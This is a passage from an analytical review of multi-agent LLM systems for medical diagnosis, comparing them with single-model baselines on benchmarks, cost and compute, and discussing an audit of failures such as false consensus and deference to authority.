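| Best conventional method | 36.60% | 70.40% | 91.40% | 89.05% |
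| Single model, plain question | 77.50% | 80.60% | 66.90% | 67.45% |
| Single model, chain-of-thought | 87.30% | 83.30% | 73.40% | 68.95% |
| The same with self-consistency | 89.90% | 83.35% | 74.50% | 69.55% |
| MedAgents | 85.25% | 83.85% | 75.90% | 77.10% |
| ColaCare | 84.65% | 83.50% | 74.45% | 74.05% |
| MDAgents | 78.80% | 77.20% | 72.25% | 67.85% |
| ReConcile | 78.00% | 77.85% | 49.00% | 70.45% |

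On 200 MedQA questions, MedAgents scored almost eight points higher than a single model given only the question, but 4.7 points lower than a single model using chain-of-thought with self-consistency. The 4.7-point gap is about the margin of error for that many questions. Whether MedAgents looks better or worse than a single model therefore depends on how the single model is prompted. MDAgents scored 11 points lower than the single model using chain-of-thought with self-consistency, a gap too large to be chance.

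MedAgents' one clear win was on radiology images, where it beat the best single-model method by 7.5 points, with a margin of error of about six points. But the best conventional program, which its developers had trained on medical images, scored 12 points higher than MedAgents.

ReConcile comes closest to the independence that designers want, because its agents run on different models. It scored about the same on MedQA as DeepSeek-V3 alone with a plain prompt, and worse on PubMedQA and the pathology images. This may be because its other two models were weaker.

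The second task was rewriting medical research for lay readers. A pipeline of nine agents did slightly worse than a single model given two examples, and conventional programs did better than both. The scores mostly measure word overlap with a reference summary, though, which favours programs trained on summaries in the same style.

The third task was predicting patients' outcomes from their hospital records. The score is the chance, in percent, that a system assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. On one set of records, DeepSeek-V3 alone scored 76.9, MedAgents 81.5 and ColaCare 82.9. The teams seem to have improved on DeepSeek-V3, the model they ran on, although each score had a standard deviation of four to five points and the single model had only one attempt. GPT-4o alone scored 86.0, and AdaCare, a conventional program designed for health records, scored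 94.3.

Teams looked best on the fourth task, analysing hospital data by writing code. On the 12 questions that involved building a predictive model from the records of patients with COVID-19, the single model got one right and produced nothing usable on six. OpenManus, a general-purpose agent framework, got five right and failed to produce a result on one. On the 12 questions that only involved extracting data from the other hospital database, the single model got ten right, as many as the best framework.

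These frameworks don't simulate doctors, so their results provide little evidence about specialist roles. They could also run the code they wrote, which the single model apparently did not do. A single model that could run its code and fix the errors might have closed much of the gap.

### Questions chosen for being hard

MedicalAgentsBench, the set of hard exam questions, comes from the group that created MedAgents. *MedAgentsBench* (Tang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes its first version, which has 862 questions.

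They tested ten models on eight question sets. From each set, or from each half of one large set, they took up to 100 questions that most of the models got wrong. To check whether models had memorised the questions, they showed each model the first half of a question and measured how closely it reproduced the second half. Four medical students rated how many steps of reasoning a question required, and the review removed 21 faulty questions.

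Models whose wrong answers helped to define the hard set are bound to score badly when they answer it directly. GPT-4o got 8.8% on the hard PubMedQA questions, where guessing among three options would get about 33%. Any other way of using GPT-4o, including in a team, therefore has an automatic advantage over that baseline. Tang, Shao and colleagues acknowledge this circularity. A single model using chain-of-thought is a better baseline because its answers were not used to select the questions.

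The table shows average accuracy over the nine parts of the benchmark. In Self-Refine, a single model criticises its own answer and revises it.

| Underlying model | Chain-of-thought | Self-consistency | Self-Refine | MedAgents | MDAgents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 19.7% | 19.4% | 20.8% | 18.3% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 25.9% | 27.3% | 25.9% | 24.2% |
| o1-mini | 28.2% | 26.3% | 29.2% | 26.8% | 26.0% |
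| o3-mini | 33.0% | 32.3% | 32.7% | 32.4% | 35.2% |

The margin of error on a difference is about three points. MDAgents did not beat chain-of-thought by more than that with any model, and MedAgents never beat it. With the first three models, Self-Refine beat MDAgents by slightly more than the margin.

Changing the underlying model had a larger effect. o3-mini, like o1-mini, is a reasoning model, built to work step by step before it answers. Moving from GPT-4o to o3-mini, both with chain-of-thought, gained 6.8 points, and Tang, Shao and colleagues found that switching to a reasoning model also lowered the cost per question. They recommend a reasoning model where the budget allows, with agents added for further accuracy. The evidence for adding agents is gains like the 2.2 points that MDAgents added on o3-mini, which could be chance.

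Their rerun may have understated the teams' performance. Each team had three roles, whereas MedAgents normally has seven experts. In the first version of the paper, MedAgents with GPT-4o scored only 8% on questions with up to ten options, but in the revised version it scored 37.7% on the same test. The earlier score is roughly what guessing would produce, so the program probably misread the agents' answers.

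The paper also describes a few cases in detail. One, which involves anchoring, is about a patient with a bone infection after a cat bite. The single model chose vancomycin, a drug for resistant staphylococci, because the infection looked severe, and it gave too little weight to the bite, which points to a different bacterium. After criticising its own answer, the same model switched to the right drug. Three agents with different personas all recommended vancomycin, and their agreement reinforced the mistake. In another case, about a patient in septic shock, the personas disagreed at first, and comparing their reasons led to the right answer. Tang, Shao and colleagues chose these cases, so the examples don't show how often discussion between agents reinforces or corrects mistakes.

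### The price of a consultation

A team's answer costs more than a single model's. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfAgents*, timed several methods on MedQA questions with GPT-4o.

| Method | Time per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One call to the model | 2.1 seconds | 48.6% |
| Self-consistency | 10.6 seconds | 51.2% |
| ColaCare | 98.3 seconds | 60.8% |
| MedAgents | 113.4 seconds | 58.8% |

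ColaCare took about 47 times as long as one call and MedAgents 54 times, but they were seven to ten points more accurate than self-consistency. However, Zhao and colleagues gave self-consistency only three samples, while the teams typically had three agents speak in each of three rounds, which takes at least nine calls.

A small calculation shows why this matters. Take the assumptions of the earlier voting example, a model that is right 70% of the time and gives one shared answer in 60% of cases. A majority of three independent samples is right 78.4% of the time and a majority of nine 90.1%, so

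- three samples: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.784 = 73.4%
- nine samples: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.901 = 78.0%

A team that only voted over nine samples would beat the three-sample baseline by almost five points, and its developers could easily attribute the gain to the specialist roles. Using nine-sample self-consistency as the baseline removes this advantage, which Bokov and colleagues would call an example of computational confounding.

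Matching the number of calls still favors the team, because each agent has to read what the others wrote, which makes later calls longer. Zhao and colleagues found that only 29% of the tokens MedAgents processed were output, and the rest were input. Matching total tokens would therefore allow self-consistency more samples. Waiting time also differs, because nine independent samples can run at the same time, but the second round of a discussion can't start until the first has finished.

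The accuracy figures in *ConfAgents* are also less reliable than the timings. MedAgents with GPT-4o scored 78.8% on MedQA in the main results but 58.8% elsewhere in the paper, which doesn't explain the difference. In the main results, one GPT-4o call with two worked examples in its prompt scored 72.4% in about a second, so MedAgents took 61 times as long to gain 6.4 points. With DeepSeek-V3, self-consistency (69.1%) did about as well as MedAgents (68.2%) and MDAgents (67.3%).

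### Teams on an equal budget

The cleanest tests at equal computation come from outside medicine and use agents without medical roles. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models, comparing a three-round debate among three agents with a majority vote over nine independent samples. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three of the four tasks. It had no advantage over the majority vote on three tasks, and on the fourth, common-sense questions, it scored 2.3 points lower.

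In the debates, teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for copies of one model. But voting over independent samples was at least as accurate with the same computation. *PACE* (2026) summarises other tests of this kind, including one in which self-consistency matched or beat debate in 93% of settings with equal budgets. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found a slight average advantage for debate over voting, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

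A single agent that writes a longer answer can also outperform a debate. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested three small models on hard questions from MMLU. One of them, Qwen, got 57.3% right with a short answer, using 253 tokens, and 60.7% after three rounds of debate, using 17,401 tokens. A single Qwen agent told to work carefully, try several approaches and check its answer got 66.7% right with 619 tokens. The longer answer also beat debate with the other two models, although Llama's three scores were within two points of each other. The prompt for the longer answer was worded differently, so part of its gain may come from the wording.

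If most questions don't need a team, a system can save money by calling one only when a single model is unsure. In ConfAgents, one agent assigns a probability to each answer option, and the system discards options below a threshold set using similar questions with known answers. If only one option remains, the system chooses it, and if several remain, specialist agents search a medical manual for evidence. On MedQA with DeepSeek-V3, ConfAgents scored 75.7% in 66 seconds, compared with 76.5% in 193 seconds when every question went to the specialists. Hou, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Collaborate*, report a similar saving on questions about medical images, with 72% fewer tokens and competitive accuracy.

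Routing by confidence has the same weakness as the complexity rating in MDAgents, since a model that is confident in a wrong diagnosis may not call the specialists. Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

### When extra agents help and when they hurt

Yubin Kim, the first author of the MDAgents paper, later led a much larger comparison of teams with single agents, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). The study covered 260 combinations of model, task and team design, and teams and single agents had the same tools and the same total number of reasoning tokens. All six tasks require a system to act, observe the result and act again, for example by browsing websites or repairing software, and none is medical.

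| Task | Success of a single agent | Best team design, relative change | Worst team design, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% | −15% |
| Planning in a Minecraft-like game | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70% |

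The average effect of using a team was −0.3%, so the type of task mattered far more than whether a team was used. Financial analysis is easy to divide, since one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. In the planning task, each step depends on the one before, but the teams divided a simple recipe into pieces and used up their tokens on messages about it.

Kim, Gu and colleagues also conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. In the formula they fitted to all the results, the benefit of more agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236 × P, where P is the single agent's success in standard deviations from the average. The benefit reaches zero at P = 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17, which they convert to roughly 45%.

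The break-even threshold could be well away from 45%, since the estimate of 0.040 has a margin that runs from −0.074 to 0.155. The second term also lost its statistical significance in a stricter test that allowed for the small number of tasks. Office work is an exception, since a single agent succeeded 63% of the time and the best team still did slightly better. However, the threshold matched 15 of the 16 results on the software and command-line tasks.

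One design in the study had agents work in isolation, as designers of medical teams recommend. It had the lowest overall success rate, 37.0% against 46.6% for a single agent. But its aggregator only joined the agents' outputs together, without comparing them or counting votes, so the result is stronger evidence against weak aggregators than against separate opinions.

A patient interview probably resembles the planning task, because a good question depends on the previous answer. Collecting laboratory results, scans and history separately is closer to the financial task. That would fit two results. In STAGE-Med, adding a second investigator with its own record helped. In MeDxAgent, having ten doctors read one conversation lowered accuracy when the system had no other additions.

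### Stronger single models

GPT-5 alone scores about 96% on MedQA. A team that corrected a quarter of GPT-5's wrong answers and introduced no new errors would gain one percentage point, which is about the margin of error, so a test on MedQA could hardly detect the benefit.

It is less clear whether the advantage also shrinks on harder material. *MedMASLab* (2026) compared five team designs with single agents on four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. Teams helped most with the 32-billion-parameter version on MedQA, but with the 7-billion-parameter version on a harder set with images. *MedMASLab* suggests that the gains may flatten as models grow, but these two results conflict. In *MedAgentsBench*, MDAgents trailed chain-of-thought by two points or more with the three weaker models and led by about two with the strongest, which is the opposite of a shrinking advantage. The differences in both studies are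 small, and the models are well behind current ones.

### The defenders' reply

Supporters of teams can reasonably reply that exam questions supply every finding, so a second specialist has nothing new to discover. Kim, Gu and colleagues agree that researchers have mostly tested teams on problems that one model can solve in a single pass, and that this may give misleading guidance about when collaboration helps. Tang, Shao and colleagues concede that their multiple-choice questions don't capture the complexity of clinical practice. The survey *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a newer, more demanding test with 12,163 cases in which a model has to draw scattered facts out of a simulated patient.

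If the reply is right that exam questions can't show what a team adds, then the developers' main evidence for MedAgents and MDAgents, their leads on such questions, doesn't show it either.

A lack of room for improvement also can't explain the results on the hard set, where even o3-mini got two-thirds of the questions wrong. Some of those errors may be unavoidable, since a method can't earn points for a correct answer when the answer key is wrong. The medical students found and removed five questions with faulty keys, but their check was not perfect. In one published example, a man who delivers packages has a high fever and an abnormal chest X-ray. The marked answer, a capsule made of D-glutamate, is correct because the anthrax bacterium has one, but the accompanying explanation attributes the capsule to the common cause of pneumonia.

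Teams may not do better on more interactive tests either. Kim, Gu and colleagues note that more agents tend to help on fixed questions, because voting cancels errors, but in tasks with many steps an early error can affect every later step. In the Aegle study, neither MedAgents nor MDAgents beat chain-of-thought at interviewing patients. Aegle did, so the best case for teams rests on systems designed to collect evidence, but these have still not been compared with a single agent given the same record and the same budget.

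## Audits of how the agents reach agreement

Accuracy scores don't show whether a team's specialists checked the evidence or just went along with one another. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined the teams' discussions to find out, in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*. Yinghao Zhu also led the MedAgentBoard comparison, and some of the group built ColaCare, one of the teams they audited.

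The MedAgentAudit method covers MedAgents, MDAgents, ColaCare, MAC, ReConcile and HealthcareAgent. In HealthcareAgent, reviewers check one doctor agent's analysis for ethical problems, emergencies and medical errors. The questions came from MedQA, PubMedQA, MedXpertQA (a harder exam set with ten options per question), and three sets of questions about pathology and radiology images.

The group collected 3,600 logs of team discussions. GPT-5.2 read 720 of them and labelled what went wrong, and two clinical experts merged its labels into a list of ten types of failure. Two experts then separately read another 360 logs and found no new types. Their agreement score was 0.76 out of 1.

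In the audit, every system answered 100 questions from each set with each of four underlying models, for a total of 14,400 cases. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, read the discussions at fixed points and recorded whether a particular failure had occurred, without influencing the discussions.

### Accuracy of the audited teams

Zhu and colleagues also gave the same questions to each underlying model alone, with a plain prompt that asked for a direct answer. These are the totals over all four models:

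| System | Text questions | Image questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 68.8% | 78.6% | 73.7% |
| MAC | 68.6% | 80.1% | 74.3% |
| ColaCare | 69.9% | 78.7% | 74.3% |
| MDAgents | 68.5% | 79.6% | 74.0% |
| ReConcile | 68.7% | 78.6% | 73.6% |
| MedAgents | 69.6% | 77.0% | 73.3% |
| HealthcareAgent | 64.9% | 75.5% | 70.2% |

With about 2,400 answers per system, the margin of error is nearly two points. Five of the six teams scored within one point of the single model, and HealthcareAgent was clearly worse. The teams had no visible advantage even over a model that answered once, without self-consistency or worked examples.

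The MDAgents row is mostly the score of a single agent, because the moderator sent only 476 of 2,395 questions to a team. When the moderator was GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash, it rated every MedQA question as simple. On MedXpertQA, the hardest set, GPT-5.2 alone answered 46% of questions correctly, yet as moderator it called a team for four questions out of 100. This supports the earlier doubt about the complexity rating.

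### How far to trust the automatic auditor

To check the auditor, Zhu and colleagues sampled 40 of its judgments for each type of failure, 20 where it had flagged the failure and 20 where it hadn't. Three medical experts reviewed each judgment without seeing the auditor's verdict, and their majority view served as the reference. The experts confirmed 152 of the 200 flags and found six failures that the auditor had missed. The auditor's average F1 score, which combines the share of its flags that are right with the share of real failures it catches, was 0.845 out of 1.

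So the auditor is too strict, because about a quarter of its flags were wrong. Its strictness varied a lot between failures:

| Failure | Share of audited cases | Flags that experts confirmed, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the first view | 98.42% | 17 |
| No specialist knowledge in a specialist's reply | 42.73% | 12 |
| Deferring to a role's authority | 28.76% | 13 |
| Recruiting the wrong specialties | 22.71% | 19 |
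| Contradicting an earlier round without new information | 18.53% | 16 |
| Inventing or misreading a finding | 16.63% | 13 |
| Leaving a conflict unresolved | 9.33% | 14 |
| Overlooking contradictory reasons for the same answer | 5.48% | 17 |
| Overriding a correct minority | 5.11% | 14 |
| Ignoring the image or evading the question | 4.59% | 17 |

A case counts as a failure if the auditor flagged even one step, so longer discussions have more chances to be counted as failures. The auditor found missing specialist knowledge in 42.73% of cases but only 17.73% of the individual replies it checked.

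The auditor may also miss many cases of rare failures. Experts found no overridden minority among the 20 unflagged steps they checked, but if one unflagged step in ten contained that failure, a sample of 20 would still contain none about 12% of the time. The experts also agreed less with each other on failures in the final stage, with agreement scores between 0.41 and 0.50 for deference to authority, overridden minorities and contradictory reasons.

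Another problem is that Gemini 3 Flash audited some teams that also ran on Gemini 3 Flash. On image questions, the auditor found misread or invented findings in 8% of the cases run on Gemini and 15% of those run on GPT-5.2. On their own, however, the two models answered almost the same number of image questions correctly, 245 and 244 out of 300. Gemini may describe images more accurately, or it may miss misreadings that it would make itself.

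### Repeated first views

The 98.42% figure is not evidence that the agents were stubborn about wrong diagnoses. For example, one PubMedQA question was whether ultrasound guidance improved a procedure. The study found no benefit in 188 patients and some benefit in the other 52, so the right answer was "maybe". A radiology agent kept repeating the result for the 52 without weighing it against the larger group, so its review left the error in place.

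But the auditor flags repetition whether the repeated view is right or wrong. It flagged this failure in all 2,395 MedAgents cases, including the 1,755 that MedAgents answered correctly. At least some of the views repeated in those 1,755 cases were presumably right, and an expert has little reason to change a correct reading. MedAgents also asks every expert to vote on a summary of the team's analyses, so an expert who agrees may have nothing to add.

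Repetition is consistent with the third premise, that agents who work apart keep their different views. But the rate of repetition undermines the idea that a second round works as a second examination. Responses that don't repeat earlier ones can be useful. In a study of intubation by helicopter crews, for example, one reviewer pointed out that 30 attempts might be too few to dismiss two tubes placed in the oesophagus.

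### Specialists without specialist reasoning

MedAgents recruited a radiologist, an internist and a surgeon to interpret a tissue slide from a cervix, a task that needed a pathologist. The auditor judged that MedAgents had recruited unsuitable specialties for 85% of the pathology questions and 5% of one set of X-ray and scan questions. The second premise is that different specialty prompts produce different views, and a team that lacks the relevant expertise can't meet it in the way its designers intend.

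Agents with suitable specialist titles didn't always reason like specialists either. An internal medicine agent described a specimen as "reddish" and "moist" but did not assess whether there was bleeding or how rich the blood supply was. The auditor found this kind of generic reply in 42.51% of MedAgents cases and 18.28% of the MDAgents cases that went to a team. These rates can't be used to rank the two systems, because the MDAgents cases were a small selection and three-quarters of them ran on DeepSeek, GLM or Qwen models.

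MAC and ReConcile give their agents no specialties, and the auditor flagged generic replies in only 15% and 17% of their cases. These rates can't be fairly compared with those of specialist teams, because the auditor judges a "cardiologist" by what a cardiologist should notice and a general doctor by a lower standard.

### Errors that become shared facts

In one pathology case, an agent chose the correct option, A, but described a specimen label as a surgical clamp and the picture as an operation in progress. The other agents accepted this description without checking it against the image, and the team reached a unanimous but false consensus on B.

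Misread or invented findings affected 17.79% of MedAgents cases and 15.55% of MDAgents team cases. They were rare on MedQA (3.49% across all systems) and common on one set of radiology questions (36.14%). They are most relevant to the fourth premise, because a misreading like "surgical clamp" in a shared record would reach every specialist. However, Zhu and colleagues did not run the same audit on a model working alone. Such a model may misread images just as often, in which case the team failed to correct these errors but did not cause them.

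Agreement on an answer can also hide disagreement about the reasons. In one case, three specialists all chose option E but relied on incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes, so at least one of their arguments was wrong. The aggregator described the conflict as a difference in terminology, and a vote count would have shown only that the specialists agreed.

### Authority and outvoted minorities

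In a case about a pelvic scan, two specialists chose A and an agent labelled "Radiology" chose B. The aggregator chose B because of that agent's title. The auditor counts relying on a title instead of checking the image as deference to authority, whichever answer is correct. MedAgents had this failure in 49.44% of cases.

The opposite happened with a brain scan. A radiology agent correctly saw that the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, were enlarged, but two other agents read them as normal and the aggregator kept the majority's answer. Trusting the radiologist would have corrected this case, but the same shortcut counts as a failure in the pelvic case. Both cases test the fifth premise, that an aggregator can recognise a correct minority view. An aggregator that relies on titles or votes can choose an answer without judging whether it is correct.

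Zhu and colleagues report that deference to authority rises from 35.30% of first-round syntheses to 68.75% of third-round syntheses, and they interpret this as a bias that strengthens during discussion. But the later rounds include only cases on which the experts still disagreed, and these were probably harder from the start. The number of analyses audited implies that at least 86% of MedAgents' cases ended after one round. Following the same cases from round to round would show whether discussion increases the deference.

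The auditor found an overridden correct minority in 157 MedAgents cases (6.56%) and in 33 of the 476 MDAgents team cases (6.93%). The MedAgents count gives a rough limit on what a better aggregator could add. If MedAgents had answered all 157 correctly without losing any other correct answers, its accuracy would have risen from 73.3% to 79.8%. Counting only the 70% of flags that experts would probably confirm, it would have reached about 78%. That gain would be worthwhile, but about three-quarters of MedAgents' 640 wrong answers involved no correct minority that the auditor noticed. All the agents probably shared many of those errors.

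### The older figure of 24% to 38%

Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, cites the first version of the audit as finding a much higher rate, with correct minority opinions suppressed in 24% to 38% of cases. That version covered 3,600 cases and described four broad patterns of failure. The current version covers four times as many cases, describes ten narrower failures, and uses newer models, including GPT-5.2, which came out after the first version.

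The current definition counts this failure only when a correct minority view appears and the aggregator then keeps the majority's wrong answer. The audit doesn't check ReConcile for this failure because ReConcile adds up votes and produces no written reasoning to examine, even though counting votes lets a wrong majority override a correct minority.

The choice of denominator could also make a large difference. The current 5.11% is a share of all audited cases, most of which had no correct minority to override. As a share of wrong answers, the 157 MedAgents cases would come to about 25%, which is inside the older range. This is only an illustration, because Seck doesn't state what the older percentage was a share of and doesn't reconcile the two figures in the main text of the current version. The current figure is better to cite, as long as it comes with its denominator.

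### Letting specialists abstain

Three designs from March and April 2026 are meant to fix these weaknesses. Their developers did not test any of them with a planted cue or with paired cases like the ones in MedEinst on which MDAgents did poorly.

*One Panel Does Not Fit All* (Lu, Lin and Zhang, 2026) describes a system called CAMP, in which an agent playing the attending physician accepts or rejects each candidate diagnosis, then picks three specialists to suit the case. Each specialist votes to keep or refuse each diagnosis, or stays neutral, and quotes the evidence. An addiction specialist can therefore abstain on a narrowed neck artery instead of being forced to cast a vote that would add noise.

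The votes lead to one of three outcomes:

- If all the specialists who took a side agree and they outnumber those who abstained, their view stands.
- If they agree but do not outnumber the abstainers, or if everyone abstained, the attending physician's initial judgment stands.
- If some vote to keep and others to refuse, the attending physician reads the evidence and decides.

In one case, two specialists rejected a diagnosis of mastitis because the patient had no fever or abscess, while the infectious disease specialist supported it because of local redness and swelling. A majority vote would have rejected the diagnosis, but the attending physician sided with the infectious disease specialist because fever and abscess may appear only later.

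Lu and colleagues tested CAMP on 2,000 hospital records from Boston. The F1 scores below are out of 100 and fall when a system misses a diagnosis or accepts a wrong one. In the majority vote, every agent had the same prompt and no specialty.

| Underlying model | Single model | Majority vote | MedAgents | CAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.68 | 85.84 | 82.77 | 87.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.78 | 74.00 | 75.54 | 82.20 |
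| Gemma-3-27B | 81.12 | 78.17 | 85.34 | 85.10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.95 | not tested | not tested | 91.31 |

CAMP clearly beat MedAgents on two models and matched it on the third. On GPT-5.4, the strongest model, CAMP led the single model by 1.4 points and got the complete set of diagnoses right for 20 more patients out of 2,000, a difference within the margin of error. With Llama, a vote without specialties beat MedAgents and came within two points of CAMP, using about 40% as many tokens. The main results include no version of CAMP that forces specialists to vote, so they can't show how much abstention contributed.

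The second rule could also preserve an anchored diagnosis. Suppose the attending physician agent accepts a diagnosis of heart failure for the woman with tuberculosis. The lung specialist refuses it, and the other two specialists abstain because the question is outside their fields. One refusal doesn't outnumber two abstentions, so the initial judgment stands, and the agents never weigh the argument of the only specialist with relevant knowledge.

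### Questioning the case with altered findings

You, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning*, have specialists ask "what if not?" An agent edits the case, for instance by removing or reversing a symptom, and compares how probable the model finds the diagnosis before and after:

gap = probability with the original case − probability with the edited case

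A large gap means that the model relied on that finding. The specialists discuss these gaps over several rounds, and if they still disagree, a judge decides.

The method had the highest average accuracy with all seven models tested, ahead of MedAgents, MDAgents and single-model prompts. The gain over chain-of-thought was 13.2 points with Llama-3.1-8B and 2.2 points with a small medical model called m1. The three test sets had only 260 cases in total. In an ablation, accuracy fell from 43.3% to 23.3% without the edited cases, a difference of only six cases out of 30.

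Unlike Ke and colleagues, who started every discussion from a wrong diagnosis, You and colleagues counted changes in both directions. Specialist agents changed diagnoses from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. In one case, a lung specialist agent attributed a patient's breathing failure to lung injury. After a neurosurgeon agent and an independent clinician agent pointed out a recent brain haemorrhage, it changed its diagnosis to fluid in the lungs caused by the brain injury.

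This study also comes closest of the three designs to measuring anchoring. Two physicians read 12 pairs of explanations, each with one from the team and one from a single model, and noted errors related to anchoring. They found nine in the team's explanations and ten in the single model's. The team made fewer mistakes about causes (four versus seven) but omitted slightly more and once investigated too much. The physicians trusted the team's explanation more in 66.7% of comparisons and the single model's more in 16.7%. The team's explanations may have been more persuasive without being much less biased, although 12 pairs are too few to be sure.

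The gap in confidence may not expose anchoring. If an agent had settled on heart failure because of a high blood marker, removing the marker would probably lower its confidence a lot. That would confirm that the marker mattered, but an anchored agent would also produce a large gap. A better challenge would be to leave the marker in place and ask what else could explain the weight loss.

### Weighting agents by their arguments

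MedCollab replaces titles and vote counts with scores for arguments. Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MedCollab*, require each specialist to link its diagnosis to evidence in the patient's record and to medical knowledge. A verifier agent scores the arguments for support, plausibility and contradictions, and the system lowers the weight of specialists who argue badly:

new weight ∝ old weight × e^(−0.8 × s)

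Here s is the specialist's inconsistency score, which ranges from 0 for sound arguments to 1 for unsupported ones. The system rescales the weights to add up to 1 after each round.

Suppose three specialists start with equal weights, and one has a well-supported minority view (s = 0.1) while the other two share a weakly supported one (s = 0.6). The minority specialist then holds 43% of the total weight after one round and 53% after two. The radiology agent's weight should have grown in this way in the brain scan case. But if the verifier rates the majority's arguments as stronger, so that the scores are reversed, the minority specialist's weight falls to 18% after two rounds. The verifier runs on the same underlying model as the specialists, so it may share their errors. For the woman with tuberculosis, it would have found support for heart failure in a high blood marker and a suggestive X-ray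 report.

MedCollab runs on GPT-4o. On the 1,500 cases of ClinicalBench, it named the correct main diagnosis in 76.9%, compared with 65.5% for GPT-4o alone. On 983 Boston hospital cases, it scored 57.7%, compared with 53.4% for GPT-4o alone and 55.0% for Gemini 3 Flash alone. Its lead over GPT-4o exceeds the margin of error on both sets. These systems received complete records, so the ClinicalBench result isn't comparable with Aegle's, which came from interviews. Zhan and colleagues did not compare MedCollab with MedAgents or MDAgents.

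Removing the verifier cut MedCollab's accuracy on ClinicalBench by 27 points, to 49.7%, and removing the step that links diseases into chains of cause and complication cut it to 52.9%. GPT-4o alone scored 65.5%, so the system did worse than a single model when either part was missing. The 27-point drop therefore overstates what the verifier would add to a single model. Giving GPT-4o alone the same verifier, and one specialist's argument to check and revise, would show how much of the gain needs a team.
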